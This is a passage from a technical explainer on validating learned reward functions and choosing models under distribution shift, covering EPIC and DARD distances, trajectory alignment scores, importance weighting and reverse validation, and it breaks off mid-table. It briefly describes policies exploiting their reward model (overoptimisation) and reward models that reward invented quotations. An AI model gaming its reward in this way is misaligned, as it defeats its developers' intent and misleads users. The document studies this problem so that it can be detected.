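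The related failure in language models is overoptimisation. McKinney and colleagues cite two early findings, from 2022 or before. One group's models learned to exploit their reward model when trained against it for too long. Another group's reward model predicted human preferences less accurately on responses it scored highly. Researchers now expect overoptimisation, and have recently studied which reward models will suffer from it and whether anyone can tell before training.

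All these experiments used the true reward to grade the fresh policies, but a team without it can still learn from the test by asking people to compare the fresh policy with the original. If the fresh policy earns a higher learned reward but people like it less, the learned reward is at fault. If it earns a lower learned reward, the optimiser may have failed. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only one training algorithm in one environment. The failure also isn't universal, as McKinney and colleagues found no significant harm to fresh policies in a small grid world when the original training ran longer.

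### Comparing reward functions directly

Relearning costs a full training run for every reward. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to measure the distance between two reward functions without training anything. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Any shaping term cancels out. The correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, computed on a sample of transitions, ignores differences in scale. The distance is D = √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

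EPIC comes with a bound on regret. For an agent that follows the best policy for the other reward,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward. K plays the same role as before: at no time may either reward's best policy make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample. The bound is very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so regret can never exceed 200. With K = 10, the bound falls below 200 only when D is under 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9997.

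The maze results show that the distance is more useful in practice than the bound suggests. The researchers designed one reward, "Mirage", to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance from true reward, random exploration | Distance, random and expert behaviour mixed | Return of a policy trained on it |
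|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, smaller distances from the true reward corresponded to better policies. But under random exploration, Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them, because random movement rarely reached the remote spot. Adding expert behaviour, which took the agent round the wall, revealed the fault. The distance therefore depends on which transitions are sampled, just as the result for the invented quotations depended on which comparisons were sampled.

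EPIC also has a weakness that mainly affects learned rewards. It removes shaping by pairing states at random, so many of its transitions are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so the scores it gives them are arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws each next state from a model of how the environment behaves, so its transitions are possible or nearly so.

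In a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, one learned reward trained a policy that earned 12.0, more than the 9.6 from training on the true reward. EPIC put this learned reward at a distance of 0.690 from the true one, while DARD put it at 0.028. On a robot-arm task, EPIC placed a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182), although the policy trained on the first earned 32.8 and the policy trained on the second earned 82.3. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin (0.064 against 0.050). DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment, and it becomes unreliable where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as happens with robots that act in very short time steps.

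Both methods need a second reward for comparison, and these experiments used the true reward, which a user doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting the largest cluster because several methods arrived at it. That is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but rewards fitted to the same annotators' comparisons will probably share the annotators' errors.

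Disagreement between two learned rewards is more informative. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the two are 0.4 apart, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward. The team wouldn't know which, but it could look for the transitions where the two differ most and ask people about those.

### Scores that use feedback alone

Two recent scores do without a reference reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares a person's ranking of trajectories (complete records of behaviour) with the ranking by total reward:

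(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

In one example, a car can drive safely (total reward 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A risky driver arrives safely nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

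When there are no ties, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy gives a coefficient of 0.8. It misses the same errors as held-out accuracy. Its practical advantages are that it applies to hand-written rewards and to gambles such as the risky driver, and that potential shaping doesn't change it as long as both items in each pair start from the same conditions.

In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. Their choice trained the better policies in 65% of cases without the coefficient and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's true evaluation metric, so the study shows only how well the coefficient works with perfect feedback.

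*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used real judgements. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by one researcher's preferences between video clips. Six of them saw the coefficient, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The paper also turns the coefficient into a training loss.

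Two experiments suggest how many comparisons the coefficient needs. In the grid world, scores from 12 ranked trajectories, which make 66 pairs, correlated highly with scores from 1,200. In the racing game, Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to predict which of two rewards would train the agent that a vision-language model preferred. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. They drew these from the same 400 preferences that they used for the test, so the true requirement may be higher. Their system collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, and they conclude that filtering rewards by the coefficient probably did little to improve their results.

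The second score tries to get finer distinctions from the same feedback. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, call it the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. It builds a ladder of policies and checks whether a reward ranks the rungs correctly:

1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the bottom rung.
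2. From the preferred trajectories, estimate how valuable each action would be if an expert took over afterwards.
3. Use these estimates to shift the bottom policy towards the expert in small steps, saving policies along the way. In theory each is better than the last.
4. Run every saved policy and add up the rewards it earns under the candidate reward.
5. Compute the rank correlation between those totals and the order of the ladder, averaged over starting states.

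The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward, and all rejected ones from a single worse policy. The design of the tests almost guaranteed this, because the researchers trained the expert on the true reward and took the worse policy from an earlier stage of training. They scored five hand-made rewards on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door.

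| Reward | Trajectory alignment, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

Trajectory alignment gave a perfect score to a reward with a large bonus for the wrong goal, because expert trajectories still earned more than mediocre ones. PPAC separated all the cases that differ in substance. This is encouraging, but the test covers only two tasks and no learned rewards, and the researchers added the faults deliberately.

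The assumption would seldom hold for our summarisation team. When a person picks the better of two mediocre summaries, their choice is not the work of an optimal writer, so the ladder would stop at mediocre summaries or might not rise steadily at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score means little outside the behaviour that the trajectories cover. They also warn that limited data can make the value estimates unreliable, which undermines the order of the ladder. In imitation learning, where the demonstrations do come from an expert, a team can also tune by matching the expert's behaviour directly.

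### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

Teams that use a public reward model often choose it by its accuracy on a benchmark, a shared set of held-out comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which leaves more room to tell good ones apart.

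A benchmark score is useful for choosing a reward model only if it predicts how good a language model becomes after training on that reward. In the most direct test, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to simulate the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in simulated true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The results were similar when a GPT model judged the trained models instead.

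They also tried an accuracy score that ignores some mistakes. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores it below the language model's current average, training will usually make the bad response less likely anyway. Ignoring such mistakes typically improved the prediction, though the correlation remained under 0.4. Giving less weight to responses that the language model was unlikely to produce did not consistently help. This is evidence against rare responses being the main reason for the weak correlation in these experiments, although a single rare response can ruin a policy in principle.

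Two other experiments found weak correlations for ordinary accuracy and much stronger ones for a different measure. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the accuracy of the verdicts had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained language models, while a score that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. However, a team choosing between good reward models will often find that their accuracies are just as close.

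*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on 17 reward models, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results and was not a statistically significant predictor. Accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60%. Accuracy can evidently predict results well when the benchmark suits the intended use. But identifying that benchmark took 17 training runs and a trusted way to grade the results, and a team with both could grade its candidate reward models directly.

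How well a benchmark score predicts performance also depends on how a team uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, they describe the scores only as a helpful signal. Performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, regardless of the benchmark score, so they warn against simply choosing the top-ranked model.

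The earlier bound suggests one reason for the difference. Picking the best of 16 responses makes any response at most 16 times as likely, so K for the resulting policy is at most 16 relative to the original model's outputs. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the penalty imposes one. Our team could therefore trust held-out accuracy more when choosing a reward model to pick among sampled summaries than when choosing one for reinforcement learning.

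## How does importance-weighted validation work, and when does it fail?

Held-out feedback shows how often a model errs on the mix of inputs in the labelled data, but a deployed system may receive a different mix. If a team knows how the two mixes differ, it can correct this error estimate with importance weighting, which counts some held-out examples more heavily than others.

Suppose a reward model compares pairs of answers, some short and some long. It prefers the wrong answer in 5% of short pairs and 40% of long ones. Short pairs make up 90% of the labelled data but only 30% of the pairs that the model will judge in use (the target). Plain validation gives an error of

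0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

The importance weight of an input is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the labelled data. Short pairs have a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and long pairs a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7. Multiplying each error by its weight gives

0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 40% = 29.5%

which is the error the model will have in use. The correction can also change which candidate wins. A rival that errs on 8% of short pairs and 20% of long ones has a plain error of 9.2% and a weighted error of 16.4%. Plain validation would reject it, although it makes little more than half as many mistakes on the target.

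### Why the weighted average equals the target error

Let p(x) be the probability density of inputs in the labelled data and q(x) their density in the target. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of a fixed candidate on input x when the correct answer is y, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With n held-out examples, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Every term has the same expected value, so it is enough to follow one of them:

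1. The expected value over the labelled data is ∫∫ w(x) ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) p(x) dy dx.
2. Writing out the weight gives ∫∫ [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) p(x) dy dx.
3. The two p(x) terms cancel, which leaves ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) q(x) dy dx.
4. If the correct answers are the same in both settings, p(y|x) = q(y|x), and the integral becomes ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) q(y|x) q(x) dy dx. This is the target error.

Step 2 requires the team to know the weights. Step 3 requires labelled data that cover every input in the target, because the cancellation fails where p(x) is zero. If the labelled data contained no long pairs, the estimate would be 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%. Step 4 assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input does not.

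In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) turned this into a procedure for choosing models. They split the labelled data into parts, train on all but one, weight the errors on the part left out, and repeat for each part. When each part is a single example, the expected score is exactly the target error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss and any learning method.

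In their toy regression, the training inputs clustered around 1 and the test inputs around 2, and the candidates were eleven straight lines fitted to a curve in slightly different ways. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.077 with weighted selection and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Selecting by the true test error gave 0.069, so weighting removed nearly all of the avoidable error. Estimating the densities from the data, with 100 unlabelled test inputs, made the results only slightly worse. The benefit was smaller in a toy classification task, where the error was 10.8% with weighted selection, 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% when selecting by the true test error.

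The effect was smaller on real data from a brain-computer interface, which predicts from electrical signals on the scalp which of two commands a person intends. These signals drift between sessions. On 14 datasets from five people, weighted selection beat ordinary cross-validation three times and tied eleven times. The three wins were by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or about one trial in a test set of 112. Weighting did no harm compared with ordinary cross-validation, but these results are weak evidence that it helped.

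### What weighting costs in data

In the example with short and long pairs, 70% of the weighted score comes from a tenth of the data. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 1,000 pairs, 900 have a weight of 1/3 and 100 have a weight of 7. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/5,000 = 200. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 pairs drawn from the target.

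Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, relate this number to the distance between the two distributions. For large samples it is about n/(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average squared weight minus one. By their formula for normal distributions, the 150 training points in the toy regression were worth only about ten. Ten were apparently enough because the candidates differed so much, but they would not have been enough to separate two good candidates.

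Another way to see the cost is through a bound on the variance. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use one based on the Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and R is the target error, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most

d × R^(1 − 1/α) − R², where d = (Σ q(x)^(α+1) / p(x)^α)^(1/α)

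The team can choose any α of at least 1. With α = 1, d is the average squared weight, which is 5 in the example, and the bound is 4.9. As α grows, the first term approaches the largest weight times the error, 7 × 0.295, and the bound falls to 1.98. The actual variance is 1.88. Either way, a few large weights are enough to make the estimate unreliable.

The variance of the weighted estimate can even be infinite. For one-dimensional normal distributions, this happens when the target variance is at least twice that of the labelled data, because the weights grow too fast in the tails. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Kouw and Loog, 2016) used validation to choose the strength of a penalty on complex models, and tested targets with up to four times the variance of the labelled data. For the widest target, the best strength was 296 on average, but ordinary validation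 gave 4, and weighted validation gave 77 even with the exact density ratio.

This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the average over many possible datasets, while a team has only one. When most of the target error comes from inputs that are rare in the labelled data, most datasets contain too few of them and give an estimate that is too low. An occasional dataset contains several and gives an estimate that is far too high, which brings the average up to the correct value.

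High-dimensional inputs make this worse. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, and each has an average squared weight of 1.1, which by itself would reduce the effective sample size by only 9%. The average squared weight for all 100 together is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so a million examples would have an effective sample size of about 73.

With images, importance-weighted validation can choose a worse model than ordinary validation does. You et al. compared settings for a classifier trained on synthetic images of objects and tested on photographs. Ordinary validation on the synthetic images picked a model with 66.4% accuracy on the photographs, while importance-weighted validation picked one with 54.7%. The best available model scored 72.6%. They attribute the poor choice to unstable weights, which arose because the synthetic images and photographs were easy to tell apart.

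### Making the weights less volatile

The weights have an average of exactly 1 over the labelled distribution, whatever the two distributions are. If the weights in a sample average more than 1, the sample contains too many heavily weighted inputs, and the estimated error is probably off in a predictable direction. A control variate uses this known average to correct the estimate:

corrected error = weighted error − b × (average weight − 1)

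The best value of b is the covariance between the weighted losses and the weights, divided by the variance of the weights.

Suppose 120 of the 1,000 held-out pairs are long, instead of the expected 100, while the group error rates stay at 5% and 40%. The weighted error is then 35.1%, which is too high, and the weights average 1.133. With b = 0.4175, the correction subtracts 5.6 points and gives 29.5% again. Over many samples, the correction reduces the standard error from 4.3 to 3.4 points. It can't reduce it further because the estimate still depends on about a hundred long pairs.

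Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, tested the correction on 100,000 simulated datasets for each experimental condition. With their standard way of estimating weights, it made almost no difference on average. But in the 10% of datasets whose weights varied most, plain weighting led to much worse settings than the corrected version. When the task was to predict high-ozone days from weather measurements, the correction also helped on average. It seems worth using everywhere, since it needs no new data and almost no computation.

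A team can also shrink the large weights and accept some bias. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes two common ways to do this. One raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other replaces q/p with q/((1 − λ)p + λq), which can never exceed 1/λ. In the example, taking the square root of each weight and dividing by the total weight raises the effective sample size from 200 to 615, but it also changes the estimated error from 29.5% to 16.8%. The amount of shrinkage is a new hyperparameter, and the team has no target labels to help choose it.

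*Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) avoids individual weights. The method estimates the probability that each input came from the labelled data, sorts the inputs by this probability and divides them into five groups. Within a group, the labelled and target inputs are roughly alike, so ordinary cross-validation can choose the settings for that group. The paper cites an older result that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. But the groups that contain most of the target inputs may have hardly any labelled data. The method then borrows labelled data from neighbouring groups, which brings back some of the bias.

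### Deep embedded validation

Teams rarely know the densities of images or texts. Deep embedded validation, the method that You and colleagues propose, estimates the weights from the features inside the candidate network:

1. Run the labelled and target inputs through the candidate and record the features it computes just before its answer.
2. Train a small classifier to tell labelled features from target features.
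3. For each held-out labelled example, divide the classifier's probability of "target" by its probability of "labelled", and correct for the sizes of the two sets. This is the weight.
4. Average the weighted losses and apply the control variate.

Step 3 works because a perfect classifier's odds are proportional to q/p. But small errors in the probabilities can change the weights a lot. With sets of equal size, a "target" probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.9% gives a weight of 999.

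The method uses features because domain adaptation methods usually train the network to make the two sets look alike, which brings the weights closer to 1 and lowers the variance. In You and colleagues' own experiments, choosing models with this method worked almost as well as choosing them with the target labels.

They also claim that the estimate is unbiased. Their argument repeats the proof for inputs, replacing inputs with features, but step 4 then requires labels to have the same relation to *features* in both settings. This doesn't follow from labels having the same relation to inputs.

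Suppose the features of the reward model from the start of the section keep no trace of length. The domain classifier then cannot distinguish labelled from target features, so every weight is 1. Deep embedded validation gives an error of 8.5%, although the target error is 29.5%. The estimate is wrong because the features omit length, which determines how often the model fails. The inputs themselves were not the problem, since the correct answers were unchanged and the labelled data covered both lengths.

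Adaptation can also align the wrong classes. A network might give drawings of dogs the same features as photographs of cats, and drawings of cats the same features as photographs of dogs. If both sets contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, the features match perfectly. The estimated error could then be zero even though the network gets every drawing wrong.

Features that lose no information would avoid the bias. Kimura and Hino describe a method that uses invertible features, which leave the density ratio unchanged. The weights then have the same variance as before, so working with features has no advantage. Using features can reduce the variance only by discarding information, and the result is unbiased only if that information is unrelated to the candidate's errors. You et al. don't establish this, and a team without target labels can't check it. The problem is worse in model selection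 because each candidate supplies its own features, and a candidate whose features capture less of the difference between the two sets may score better as a result.

### Weighting comparisons for a new policy

Reward models for language have one big advantage here. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so nobody has to estimate the densities. If the old policy π₁ wrote the responses that people compared, and the team wants to know how the reward model performs on responses from a new policy π₂, the weight of a pair (A, B) is

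w = π₂(A) π₂(B) / (π₁(A) π₁(B))

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) derive this weight in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Using the weight requires the prompts to stay the same and the team to know which model wrote each response. Coverage holds in theory because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

The team can approximate the weights before training the new policy by putting the reward model's scores into the formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty. Real training may produce a different policy, but the approximation gives an early warning.

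Reward model B overrated the one summary in 1,000 with an invented quotation. Two of the 1,000 held-out pairs contained such a summary. At a penalty strength of β = 0.5, model B's ideal policy invents quotations in 29% of summaries, and each of those two pairs has a weight of about 205, compared with about 0.51 for an ordinary pair. Weighting therefore raises model B's error from 10% of pairs to 50% of total weight. Model A's weighted error on the same pairs is 5.5%, although the two models had the same plain accuracy.

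But two pairs now carry almost half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about ten. About one in seven held-out sets of this size would contain no such pair, and model B would look fine. With β = 0.3, the policy invents quotations in 96% of summaries, so 92% of its pairs have invented quotations in both summaries, compared with about one in a million pairs in the old data.

A general limit follows from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight under the new policy. The average squared weight under the old policy equals the average weight under the new one. By Jensen's inequality, which *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses in the same way, that average is at least exp(KL). Therefore

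effective sample size ≤ n × exp(−KL)

At a divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of less than five. The two responses in a pair are drawn independently, so the pair's divergence is twice that of a single response. A policy therefore reaches this point at 5 nats per response. Ackermann and colleagues plot training runs on a scale that extends to 80 nats.

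*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this limit is not overly pessimistic. When the log weights cluster around their mean, importance weighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples to be accurate in general, and about that many are enough.

They also show that the usual estimate of the variance can be misleading. It comes from the same data as the weighted average, so it looks small when the heavily weighted examples are missing. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this share is below a threshold such as 1%. In the held-out set with two invented quotations, the heaviest pair has 22% of the weight, which is a clear warning. A set with no such pairs would pass because all its weights are equal, but those weights would average 0.51 instead of 1. A team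 that can compute exact weights should check their average too.

Weighting is more practical when the reward model only picks the best of 16 sampled responses. If there are no ties, the average squared weight is about 8.3 for one response and 68 for a pair, so 100,000 comparisons give an effective sample size of about 1,500.

### Recent work on correcting reward models

Ackermann and colleagues use the weights to train reward models, not to validate them, but this is still a good test of whether the weights are usable. A reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to be more accurate on some responses than on others. Standard training makes it accurate on the old policy's responses, and more data of the same kind won't change that. They therefore train a policy for a while, refit the reward model to the original comparisons with weights for the current policy,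 and then resume training the policy, all without collecting new labels.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, three rounds with the full weights came close to the best possible policy, while ordinary training stalled. For language models, the weights were raised to the power 0.001 to control the variance, as the limit on effective sample size would suggest. At that power, a pair that has become a million times less likely keeps almost 99% of its weight, so the correction barely distinguishes it from any other pair.

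The method still did well when a large reward model, used in place of human judges, compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.9% for standard training to 73.6% after three rounds. But the method also changes the drift penalty, so that each round penalises distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one random seed, the win rate was 59.6% for standard training, 67.5% for the new penalty alone, and 71.7% for the full method. About two thirds of the gain came from the penalty, so the result supports the whole procedure much more than it supports importance weighting. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, where standard deviations were 1.7 to 2.7 points for these two methods.

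If there are twenty candidate policies, each produces a different target distribution. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which deals with online advertising, trains a single reward predictor on logged data weighted towards a mixture of all the candidate policies. Validation could use the same mixture, so that every reward model is tested on the same weighted data. The advertising system must still estimate the weights, and it can correct only for situations that appear in its logs.

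Importance weighting can't correct mistakes in the annotators' judgements. If confident wording fools the annotators, a policy trained on their feedback will probably write more confidently, and weighting will then count comparisons between confident summaries more heavily. A reward model that has learned the annotators' bias could therefore score better with weighting than without it.

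## What does reverse validation test?

Importance weighting corrects the score on labelled data by giving more weight to examples that resemble the target. Reverse validation instead treats a candidate's answers on the target as if they were correct, trains a second model on them, and checks whether this second model can reproduce the original labels.

### The round trip

Take the team with labelled photographs of animals (the source) and unlabelled drawings (the target). Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the paper that presents DANN, score each combination of hyperparameters as follows:

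1. Set aside a tenth of the photographs and a tenth of the drawings.
2. Train a forward model on the other photographs, with their labels, and the other drawings, without labels.
3. Label the drawings with the forward model. Researchers call these guesses pseudo-labels.
4. Train a reverse model with the same algorithm and settings. The drawings and their pseudo-labels now serve as the source, and the photographs, without their labels, as the target.
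5. Measure the reverse model's accuracy on the photographs from step 1, whose true labels the team knows.

The team then keeps the settings with the highest accuracy. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a version that divides both datasets into several parts, holds out each part in turn and averages the results.

Reverse validation assumes that good pseudo-labels carry information about the source. If the drawings are mostly labelled correctly, a model trained on them can learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, so it should also recognise the animals in photographs. Random pseudo-labels contain no information about the animals, so a model trained on them should do no better than guessing on the photographs.

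### From comparing learners to tuning networks

*ReverseTesting* (Fan and Davidson, 2006) is an early version. It chooses between learning algorithms when the labelled data are a biased sample, such as the volunteers in a hospital's drug trial. Two algorithms, A and B, each train on the labelled data and label the target data. Each algorithm then trains separately on each set of pseudo-labels, which produces four reverse models. A wins only if its pseudo-labels lead to the more accurate reverse model with both algorithms. If A's pseudo-labels do better with one algorithm and B's with the other, the method declares a tie.

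Fan and Davidson compared four common algorithms on five standard datasets. To create a bias, they sorted the training examples by one feature and deleted the first quarter. ReverseTesting got 25 of the 30 pairwise comparisons right, and three of its five failures were ties. Ten-fold cross-validation got 17 right, and leave-one-out validation, which holds out one example at a time, got 15, no better than chance. On data about charity donations and credit card fraud, ReverseTesting got all 12 comparisons right and cross-validation got 7.

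The paper reports that overall, ReverseTesting picked the best algorithm 84% of the time, cross-validation 68% and leave-one-out 40%. These figures combine the 30 comparisons with 20 entries from rankings on newsgroup articles, where the bias was small or absent and ReverseTesting and cross-validation produced identical rankings. On the deliberately biased data alone, the figures are 83%, 57% and 50%. The comparisons also reuse the same algorithms and datasets, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent trials.

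Zhong, Fan and colleagues (2010), in *Cross Validation Framework to Choose Amongst Models and Datasets for Transfer Learning*, combined reverse validation with density-ratio weighting and called the result transfer cross-validation. The weights correct for a change in the mix of inputs, while the reverse step is meant to measure how well a model captures the relation between inputs and labels in the target. Transfer cross-validation did better than both ordinary cross-validation and a method that only corrected the mix of inputs at judging wine quality, ranking web users and sorting texts.

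Later researchers disagree about whether transfer cross-validation needs labelled target data. You and colleagues say it does, and reject it for domain adaptation for that reason. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* attributes to the 2010 paper a principle that needs only unlabelled target data, and Ganin and colleagues present their label-free procedure as a variant of it. The 2010 abstract offers the method as help for people who lack labels, but is compatible with either reading. Either way, the five steps above need no target labels.

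Those steps also drop a useful feature of ReverseTesting, which trains the same algorithms on both sets of pseudo-labels so that a difference in the scores reflects the labels. When each candidate runs in reverse with its own settings, the score also depends on how well those settings suit the reverse task. But the simplification saves a lot of computation. Comparing twenty candidates with Fan and Davidson's method would require training 400 reverse models, because each of the twenty algorithms must learn from each of the twenty sets of pseudo-labels.

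Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation to choose among 18 settings of DANN. The task was to judge whether product reviews were favourable after training on reviews of a different kind of product, for example training on books and testing on kitchen appliances. DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy over twelve such tasks, and an ordinary network tuned the same way averaged 76.1%. The experiment didn't include oracle selection, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the chosen settings were than the best ones. *Sample-to-Sample Correspondence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) provides more direct evidence, since the settings chosen by reverse validation matched the best results in most cases.

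### How wrong labels pass

Reverse validation, like deep embedded validation, can fail to detect adaptation that swaps cats and dogs. After such a swap, the forward model labels every drawn dog "cat" and every drawn cat "dog", so its accuracy on the target is zero.

The reverse model learns from these pseudo-labels. If it matches the groups in the same way, it connects the drawn dogs, now labelled "cat", with the photographed cats, so it labels every photographed cat "cat" and every photographed dog "dog". The second mistake cancels the first, so reverse validation gives a perfect score to a model that mislabels every drawing.

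The same thing happens with more classes. Ten groups of photographs can be paired with ten groups of drawings in 3,628,800 ways, only one of which is correct. If the reverse run applies the same pairing backwards, every pairing scores 100%. Reverse validation therefore tests whether the source labels are recovered after going to the target and back, which can happen even when the target labels are wrong.

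Reverse validation is better at catching models that merge classes. In one experiment in *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018), a network for recognising cars in surveillance images never predicted about 30 of the 181 car models in the test set. A reverse model trained on predictions like these as pseudo-labels would have no examples of the missing cars, so it would misclassify the source photographs of them.

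Bruzzone and Marconcini (2010), in *Domain Adaptation Problems*, developed a similar method called circular validation, which accepts a candidate if the reverse model reaches a threshold, 85% in their experiments. They explicitly assume that a bad solution for the target never leads back to a good one for the source. The false pass violates this assumption, but no such case occurred in their three tests. One test used 300 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and rotated them by 10 to 60 degrees to make the target. The other two used brain signals recorded a week apart and satellite images taken ten months apart.

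Rotating the crescents by 180 degrees would break the assumption, because each crescent would then lie where the other had been. A model trained on the source would label every target point wrongly, yet the reverse model would score perfectly. No validator could detect the error without a target label, since the unlabelled target points would look exactly like a fresh sample from the source. Circular validation's perfect record therefore depends on shifts mild enough for the original labels to remain a good starting point.

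### How right labels fail

Bruzzone and Marconcini acknowledge that their method will reject some good solutions, since settings that suit one direction may not suit the other. It accepted 52% of the good solutions with the crescents rotated by 20 degrees and 49% with the satellite images. Losing the rest may be tolerable for a team that needs only one good model. The accepted solutions for the satellite images averaged 90.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the best candidate and 75.7% without adaptation.

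A weak reverse learner can also misrank candidates. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* gives an example from Office31, with Amazon product images as the source and webcam images as the target. The reverse models had the same architecture as the forward models but were trained without adaptation.

| Source of the labels for the webcam images | Accuracy of those labels | Reverse model's accuracy on the source |
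|---|---|---|
| DANN | 72.33% | 66.21% |
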